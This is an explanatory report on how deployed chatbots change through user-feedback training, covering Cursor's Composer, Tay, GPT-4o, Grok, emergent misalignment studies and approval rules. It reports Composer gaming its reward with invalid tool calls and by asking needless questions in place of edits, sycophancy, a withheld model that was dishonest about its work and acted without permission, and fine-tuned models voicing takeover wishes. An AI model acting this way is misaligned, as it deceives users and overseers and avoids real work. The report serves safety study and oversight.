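Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One was to write invalid tool requests on tasks where it would probably fail. To use a tool, such as a command that opens a file, Composer must write a request in a valid format. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid request, so those tasks produced no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

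The other problem was that Composer began to ask more clarifying questions and make fewer edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit carried no penalty. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage them when the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

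The simplified Tab reward shows why this was easy to miss. Tab gets zero reward for showing no suggestion, which is what Cursor wanted when a suggestion would probably be wrong. Composer could similarly avoid an edit by asking a question, but a programmer who has asked for a change usually wants an attempt. Avoiding edits also complicates the A/B result for lasting edits, because a model that declines difficult edits can have a larger share of its edits survive while completing less work. Cursor therefore needs to report the editing rate alongside that result.

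### Fast learning or trained raters

Jackson and colleagues argue for learning quickly from users because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. They add that real users are less forgiving than an artificial test, so each reward hack in effect becomes a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice. If Composer keeps asking pointless questions, people complain and engineers can see the editing rate fall. But a user who doesn't notice a security flaw in working code will keep the edit, and the system will record a success within the hour, though the flaw may come to light a year later. A rater with the right expertise and enough time has a better chance of catching it.

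Speed also makes thorough testing harder. Meta released its post-launch character models three to six weeks apart, which left time to test each for a week. Cursor could release a checkpoint every five hours, or about 33 a week. Each might pass a check for serious regressions while small declines added up. If every update reduced the editing rate by 0.2%, the rate would fall by about 6% in a week. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed version from a month earlier, as well as with the previous one, would make such drift easier to see.

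Trained raters let a developer define what counts as good and correct known biases. They can reward a necessary question or a justified refusal that users would not appreciate. But they work more slowly, their judgements go out of date, and they can share a bias that only real users would reveal. Raters asked to choose the more "engaging" reply also have no reason to protect a user's long-term interests. Version 12 shows that a reward built on their choices still needs limits and live checks.

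Developers can train on fresh data without letting users' reactions directly determine the reward. Meta's experiment with recent prompts suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on current conversations, which raters can also judge. Cursor still relies heavily on artificial tasks. It used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and found that they too led to reward hacking.

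Training directly on user reactions is easiest to justify where users can quickly see whether the result is right, as with a short code suggestion. In companionship, medical advice or long pieces of software, a pleased reaction is weaker evidence that the result is good. In those cases, a developer would do better to use complaints and abandoned conversations to decide what raters should examine, and to base the reward on the raters' judgements.

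## Incidents in which a deployed system's behaviour shifted

Meta was able to end a disappointing live test after a week, before most users had seen the new version. In the incidents below, the altered chatbot had already reached the public. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each had to explain a sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour, but only OpenAI has said that new training contributed to it.

| Incident | Weights | System prompt or other software | Text from users |
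|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Not disclosed | A "repeat after me" feature copied users' words | Users dictated many of the worst tweets |
| GPT‑4o, April 2025 | New training changed them | OpenAI edited the prompt afterwards, as a stopgap | Stored memories made some cases worse |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | No reported change | Someone edited the prompt without authorisation | No reported role |
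| Grok, July 2025 | Unchanged, according to xAI | An update brought back an old instruction | Posts on X set the tone of replies |

### Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft called it an experiment in "conversational understanding". NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) quotes a promise from Microsoft's website: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China with 40 million users, so it had some reason to expect a launch without problems.

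On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from posts on 4chan, a message board popular with internet trolls. The first 4chan thread about Tay began at 11:00. For nearly six hours, users provoked the chatbot more or less at random, and Thomas found no sign that this had corrupted it. At about 16:50, a user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later another user posted instructions for doing this.

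Users needed no skill to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post offensive sentences. A user asked Tay to repeat something, Tay replied that it would, and the user typed an offensive sentence, which Tay then posted. The user could share a screenshot of only Tay's post, which made the sentence look like Tay's own. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch and deleted many of the tweets.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on a security blog, claims to have analysed tens of thousands of the tweets and found that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. The blogger published only a small, non-random sample, so this estimate is hard to check.

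Users did not dictate all of Tay's strange tweets. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge also found that Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and written "i love feminism now" within 15 hours, which suggests that trolls had not steadily converted it to one point of view.

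### Nobody outside Microsoft knows what Tay learned

The common account is that Tay learned to be racist from its users. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe it as learning from its interactions on Twitter. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case under "poisoning" and states that Tay used those interactions as training data. The account persists in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025), which attributes Tay's shutdown partly to what it wrote after learning from conversations.

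The public evidence does not show that anything users wrote changed Tay's weights on the day, though Microsoft encouraged the idea that it did by saying in one statement about Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The Gervais tweet has at least four possible explanations.

- Data from before the launch. Microsoft's website stated that it had built Tay from "relevant public data" after cleaning and filtering. An odd link between Hitler and atheism could have come from there.
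- Stored phrases. A chatbot can save what people write and reuse it later without any training. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) reports that Microsoft designed Tay to incorporate users' text, yet calls "learning" an inappropriate word for what it did.
- Adaptation to one person. Walker (2016) quotes a Tay developer who said that the chatbot got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you", which could mean that it adjusted to each user separately.
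- Live training. Microsoft may have updated a shared model during the day, as the common account assumes.

Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations. He then looked for an example, found none, and withdrew the claim on the same page. He also suggested that "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule left over from development, but he had no access to the code, so this is a guess too.

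The timing he reported fits a command better than gradual learning. If abuse were slowly changing the model, six hours of it should have had some visible effect before anyone found the command. A stronger test would have been to ask Tay the same harmless questions from a new account in the morning and again in the evening. Worse answers in the evening would have suggested that Tay had carried something over from other users, but they wouldn't have shown whether it had stored their phrases or changed its weights.

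Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised on 25 March and blamed a "critical oversight". He did not elaborate, according to Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. PCWorld also noted that Lee had not explained how the attack worked, although many people believed that Tay learned the phrases it repeated.

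A developer who wants to avoid Tay's failure would remove the copying feature if that was the cause, or filter the training data, as in Ju and colleagues' experiments with simulated trolls, if the cause was training on hostile messages. The available evidence supports the first remedy much more strongly. Tay is therefore a poor example of what happens when a company trains a model on user feedback, although people often use it as one.

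On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and it got stuck posting the same message several times a second until the company took it offline again.

### The GPT‑4o update, April 2025

In OpenAI's case, the weights certainly changed. The update combined several separate improvements meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

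Users soon noticed that the model praised trivial messages extravagantly and approved of rash decisions. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. If the user with the broken boiler announced that they would stop paying rent, a sycophantic model would congratulate them on standing up for themselves instead of warning them that they could be evicted.

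OpenAI had run its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of these checks was designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. The expert testers did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

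The A/B tests were also less independent of the training than they appeared. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the new reward had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model trained this way will usually score well on those ratings whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI then had to weigh favourable numbers against testers' vague unease, and it chose to launch. That decision had some merit at the time, since experienced testers will have doubts about almost any new version, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have looked into the doubts more closely before deciding. Sharma and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and running a few of them would have taken little effort compared with a public rollback. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

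Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the incident was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' judgements block a launch.

### The prompt patch and the rollback

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, a change it said was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began switching back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

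Correcting the behaviour with a prompt was faster, but it left the new weights in place. A model with a strongly learned behaviour may not follow an instruction against it in every conversation. An instruction can also hide a fault from anyone who checks only the finished product.

The sycophantic version was generally available for about three days before the rollback began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the version reached many people even in that short period.

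### How much of the blame belongs to the thumbs

In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each of the changes to ChatGPT had looked beneficial on its own but that they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift. People often summarise the incident as ChatGPT learning flattery from the thumbs-up button, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

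Changes that look harmless separately can combine badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the candid answer about the rent scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the main reward, but 0.6 lower on a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developer weights the main reward at 0.7 and the ratings reward at 0.3. A separate change, perhaps to memory, tailors flattery better to the user, which cuts the candid answer's lead on the main reward to 0.2. The candid answer would still score higher overall after either change alone, but after both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04.

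| Training | Candid answer's overall lead |
|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.30 |
| Thumbs added | 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| Memory change only | 0.20 |
| Thumbs and memory change together | 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04 |

The candid answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both. A team that tested each change separately would see nothing wrong, though it might notice that the lead had shrunk to 0.03, but only if it was measuring candour.

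The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare otherwise identical versions trained with and without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its published account includes no such comparison.

In a simpler explanation published a few days before the longer one, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described teaching models with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a general practice, whereas the longer explanation described the reward based on those ratings as an addition in this update. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings this way, since it had been collecting them for years. The two explanations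 are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to select training examples, but the company has not explained the difference.

Two pieces of research from elsewhere make the suspicion about the thumbs reward more credible, though neither tested the April update. In Meta's heart experiment, replies became more cheerful and less helpful as the weight on user reactions rose. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia published a mathematical analysis of how reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify biases in preference data, and derived a correction that penalises unwarranted agreement.

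The effect of memory is harder to assess. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later reported that features that adapt an assistant to a user over repeated sessions can make it more sycophantic. If memory had this effect, two people using the same checkpoint that weekend could have seen quite different levels of sycophancy, and a tester whose account had no saved memories could have missed the most sycophantic responses.

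The incident has also entered the debate about chatbots and mental health. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that "heightened sycophancy" was a design feature of ChatGPT that contributed to his death. The claim concerns the product's design and is not evidence of which reward caused the April shift. A lawsuit could, however, reveal internal test results that OpenAI has not published.

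### Changes to Grok's instructions, February and May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. In February and May 2025 its behaviour changed because somebody edited its system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the February case as a misinformation incident. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" both times.

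The May incident is better documented. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement from xAI in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. Another user asked how often HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly and then moved on to South Africa, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

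A clumsy instruction in the system prompt might well produce irrelevant replies like these. The prompt also applies to conversations about baseball, so the model may follow the instruction where it makes no sense. Platformer mentions two computer scientists who also suspected the prompt, because editing it is a very fast way to change a chatbot's output for someone who doesn't care about side effects.

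Grok's explanation to one user was that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. It also produced what it presented as the text of the new instruction. These outputs are weak evidence on their own, because a model can sometimes quote its prompt correctly but can also invent a plausible one. xAI later confirmed the general explanation in a statement, but not the wording.

xAI told the public that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It did not identify the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. The company reversed the edit, published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised stricter controls.

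In the same week, Grok's output also cast doubt on the historical consensus about how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible. A prompt about South Africa would not obviously affect answers about the Holocaust, so the two faults may have had different causes despite appearing so close together.

The GPT‑4o update went through evaluations, expert testing and a live experiment, but OpenAI misjudged the results, whereas xAI's edit in May, by the company's account, avoided review altogether, so better raters or a better reward model would not have prevented it.

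### The update that made Grok echo X, July 2025

On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated software that feeds into the Grok bot on X. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". It sometimes made Nazi references unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July. According to a copy of the company's statement on the website *Groks instructies*, the update was active for 16 hours.

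xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time. It said that the update had brought back old code it no longer meant to use. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the old code put an outdated instruction into the system prompt, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. xAI maintained that the underlying language model was not at fault.

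An instruction like this can look harmless when a developer tests it on ordinary posts, where the bot might just answer a joke about the weather with another joke. But when someone posts a racist rant, the same instruction makes the bot more likely to join in. Users' posts therefore influenced Grok strongly without becoming training data.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and therefore easy to manipulate. xAI later said that one of its updates had made Grok more vulnerable, and that people who were not trying to manipulate it could trigger the behaviour by asking about an extremist post. If so, Musk's explanation was incomplete. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and announced that it would publish the new prompt.

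### Finding the cause from outside

A fast recovery suggests that the fault lay in a prompt, but does not prove it. A developer can also restore an old checkpoint quickly, as OpenAI did in about a day, or train and release a new one within about five hours, as Cursor has done.

Outsiders can learn more when the developer also sells direct access to the model. They can ask it the same questions with and without the product's system prompt. If the answers are strange only with the prompt, the prompt is the likely cause; if they are strange either way, the weights are more likely to be the cause. This test is possible if the company publishes the prompt it was using during the incident, not just the corrected one.

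Otherwise the public depends heavily on what the company says. Companies have engineers' records that nobody else can see, but they also have a reputation to protect. Microsoft emphasised a coordinated attack by users, and xAI an employee who had broken the rules. Both explanations may be accurate, but they draw attention away from the ordinary decisions that left the systems exposed. OpenAI's account is more credible on this point because the company admitted that it saw a warning and launched anyway, though it described the test results only in general terms.

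### Shifts that go unnoticed

These incidents became public because the behaviour was extreme and people shared examples of it, so they are little help in estimating how often a chatbot changes in ways that nobody notices. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT‑4o by then and withdrew one of them for sycophancy, but the other four may also have caused unwanted changes. We also can't tell from these cases how many candidate versions developers rejected before release.

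OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Users who do not know that a model has changed may attribute a strange answer to chance or to how they worded the question.

Small shifts are especially easy to miss. Suppose an update raises the share of false claims that a chatbot agrees with from 10% to 11%. A user who makes ten false claims a month would see the chatbot agree with about one of them both before and after the update. A developer that tested each version on 1,000 false claims could easily mistake the difference for random variation. With 10,000 claims for each version, it would have a reasonable chance of detecting the change, but only if it had decided beforehand to measure agreement with false claims.

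## Rules and procedures for approving changes to a deployed model

Training a chatbot to write shorter letters changes the same weights it uses to discuss medicine, write code and answer people in distress. Nobody can tell what else has changed by reading the weights, so even a small adjustment needs testing, and somebody needs the authority to stop the change. Experiments since 2025 have shown that the side effects can be much broader than one would expect from the training data.

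### Narrow training, broad changes

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after training on one narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT‑4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code.

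Two controls help explain this. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and fine-tuning on insecure code did not either when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the model may have learned something more general from examples of deceiving the user.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting results, but about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

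Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 neutral phrases for the models to complete. One phrase was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek‑V3.1, a very large open-weight model, wrote about ending the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote about threatening the other person with a gun. An AI judge scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured the difference between the two versions' scores. The secure-code version served as a control, since any fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour a little.

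GPT‑4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open-weight models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. DeepSeek‑V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still no worse than the control's. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early preserved an average of 93% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT‑4o early because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give them intermediate checkpoints. Instead, they made each adjustment to the model much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

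Early stopping is less reassuring than these averages suggest. A checkpoint counted as safe if the gap was not statistically significant, so a small gap could have been missed. Under hostile prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version. All 12 models the researchers trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill.

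Size is also only part of the explanation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty as it ran reduced the share only to between 21% and 24%.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust quick repairs. The researchers trained a smaller model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to fix the model, and the fix survived the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the bad advice could misalign the model again. A standard test of whether the model complied with harmful requests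 also gave little warning of the misalignment, because the harmful answers came in reply to innocent questions.

Other repairs can hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. All three made misalignment less common, but particular prompts still triggered it, including some harmless ones.

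Developers may unknowingly train a coding assistant on insecure code, because a rater who can't spot a vulnerability may approve the code and a programmer may keep it. The main experiments used datasets of bad examples, so they don't show how much harm a few such mistakes among thousands of good ratings would do.

### Customer fine-tuning with harmless data

Some developers let business customers fine-tune a private copy of a model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and hosts the copy. An insurer, for example, might upload 2,000 well-written replies to claims.

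Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that researchers first found this when they fine-tuned a leading model on ordinary instructions and answers, and that others have since found it in several families of open-weight models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety behaviour. This may be because safety behaviour depends on a small part of what the weights encode, which general training easily overwrites. However, *SafeTune* cites research that found safety and ability harder to separate than this implies.

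Screening the customer's data for offensive or dangerous text doesn't solve the problem. *DataShield* (2026) reports that standard toxicity filters miss the harmless-looking examples that cause the damage. The insurer's replies would pass such a filter because there is nothing wrong with them.

The finished model therefore needs its own tests, and one round may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends fine-tuning and testing a model several times, across the range of settings available to customers. Few insurers are equipped to do this. The developer is better able to run the tests but doesn't know what the insurer considers a good reply, so the developer and the insurer each have to approve a different part of the result.

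### A controlled change, step by step

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to write shorter letters after many complaints like those from the user with the broken boiler. A careful procedure could have ten steps.

1. Proposal. The team writes down what should change, what must stay the same and which results would stop the release. Doing this before training makes it harder to explain away a bad result.
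2. Data check. Staff find out who supplied the ratings and under which instructions, and read a sample. They also check for accidental patterns. If the short letters are also the rude ones, the model may learn rudeness.
3. Training. The team saves and tests several checkpoints along the way, since the last is not necessarily the best.
4. Offline tests. The team compares the candidate with the current version on subjects unrelated to letters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a test that measures how far fine-tuning has shifted eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, against a control trained on matched harmless data. It also tracks ability, coherence and refusals, so that a model that has merely become less capable does not look dangerous.
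5. Expert trial. Some testers use accounts with saved memories, and all of them record their concerns before they see the scores.
6. Limited A/B test. At least one important measure should be something the model was not trained to raise.
7. Named approver. One person outside the team decides, and gives written reasons for overruling any objection.
8. Staged release. The developer might move from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone, with a pause at each stage.
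9. Monitoring. Staff watch complaints and repeat the offline tests on the live product, including its system prompt and memory.
10. Rollback. The developer keeps the old checkpoint and the prompt that went with it, and has practised restoring both.

Adding tests can make the decision harder, because a harmless update becomes more likely to fail at least one. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, that likelihood is 64%. The team should repeat a failed test on fresh questions, under a rule set before testing starts, because without such a rule it will be tempted to dismiss the failures it dislikes.

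Staged release helps catch faults too rare to show up in a laboratory test. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about nine times in ten, while 30,000 conversations will include at least one case about 95% of the time, though somebody still has to recognise it. For a product with 500 million weekly users, a 1% stage exposes five million people to the changed model.

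### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI already had most of these steps when it released the sycophantic GPT‑4o update in April 2025. The weakness was that the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had mainly used its tests for invented facts and deception to track progress rather than to decide whether to launch.

In May 2025 the company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a formal reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In some cases it would let volunteers test a model before launch in an "alpha" trial.

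OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests for at least one major launch. The GPT‑5 system card, a safety document published with the model in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT‑5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o (lower is better). But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so this result has the same weakness as the April A/B tests. A test by outsiders with different questions would be stronger evidence.

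The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is GPT‑6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission. This decision was harder to avoid than the one in 2025 because the model had done poorly in alignment tests, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop a launch because a few testers felt that something was off.

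The other promises are harder to check. OpenAI's release notes mention small changes, such as the August 2026 clarification about false premises, but published test scores don't show how much weight OpenAI gave testers' opinions. And because OpenAI promised alpha trials only "in some cases", skipping one would almost never break the promise.

By November 2026 the procedure had become more formal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each new stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" doesn't specify which decisions get this extra scrutiny.

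### Approving a system prompt

Edits to a system prompt also need review. After the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own, and a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems missed, according to the statement published by VentureBeat. The public could comment on each change to the prompts on GitHub. But heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how someone had gained such access or why nobody noticed at first, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks would prevent a similar edit.

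xAI could easily have missed Grok's July 2025 fault even if it had checked employees' manual edits to the prompt, because the instruction that caused it came from old code. xAI would have had a better chance of catching the fault by reviewing the full text the model received after the update and testing the model with that text on hostile posts as well as friendly ones.

### Approval before training continues

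Training itself can also be risky if the model can use tools. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced ("frontier") models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal document as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

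A safety case has to connect evidence to a claim. A developer might claim, for example, that a model in training can't reach the internet. The evidence could be a description of the network and a record of determined attempts to escape it. A reviewer can then ask what would happen if one of the barriers failed.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed practices.

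- People and AI agents clean the training data, and graders penalise attempts to cheat.
- Developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they will stop.
- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach it to hide its intentions from the people who monitor that reasoning.
- Software stores records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter, and can pause a run when it detects dangerous behaviour.

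The proposal covers reinforcement learning, not the release of the finished model. It would catch a reward that encourages cheating more readily than one that encourages flattery, unless the developer included flattery among the risks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

### Changes approved in advance: US medical software

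The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some updates to medical software before they are made. Under its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

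In an invented example, a manufacturer sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays of adults' wrists. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 92% of fractures on a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. A retrained version that finds 94% and meets the limit on false alarms could go to hospitals under the plan. If the manufacturer wanted the software to read children's X-rays as well, the manufacturer would generally have to submit a new application, however well the new version performed, because the plan doesn't cover children.

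The guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The duty to get a device approved comes from the underlying law.

This approach suits a product with a narrow purpose and a clear pass mark, and a goal like making a chatbot warmer has neither. A chatbot developer could still approve a class of small changes in advance, such as adjusting the length of practical letters, and require a full review for anything that affects emotional support or medical advice.

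### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act (2024) includes a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

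Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, a recruitment tool might rank applicants and then learn from the careers of those who were hired. If it wrongly ranks older applicants low, few of them are hired, and the new data contains little that could correct the mistake. The employer could interview some low-ranked applicants to find out whether the tool was wrong.

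These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so neither article would normally cover a change like the April 2025 update. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces those risks, along with the catastrophic risks covered by California's law on frontier AI. An update that made a chatbot flatter users would have to cause serious, widespread harm to clearly count as either kind of risk.

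### What slow approval costs

Delay is a burden for the developer. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

A slow review can also harm users by delaying improvements. Suppose a chatbot answers a million medical questions a week, and an update would cut dangerous errors from 2% to 1% of answers. Each week of review then allows 10,000 avoidable errors. Suppose the update also has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would cause 500,000 equally dangerous answers before a rollback, or 25,000 on average. A week of testing that catches half of such faults prevents 12,500 dangerous answers on average, slightly more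 than the delay allows. A second week that catches another tenth of the faults prevents only 2,500 and allows another 10,000.

How long a review should take depends on what the update might break and how quickly the developer could reverse it. An emergency rollback to an approved version should need much less review than a new reward. It still needs some care, because the older version may not work with software that has changed since.

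A cycle as short as Cursor's leaves no time for a full review of each checkpoint. A reviewer could instead approve the reward, the data sources and a set of limits, and let software release only checkpoints that stay within those limits. Any change to the reward would go back to the reviewer. This resembles the FDA's plans. An automatic check can only enforce limits that somebody thought to set.

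### Evidence that the procedures work

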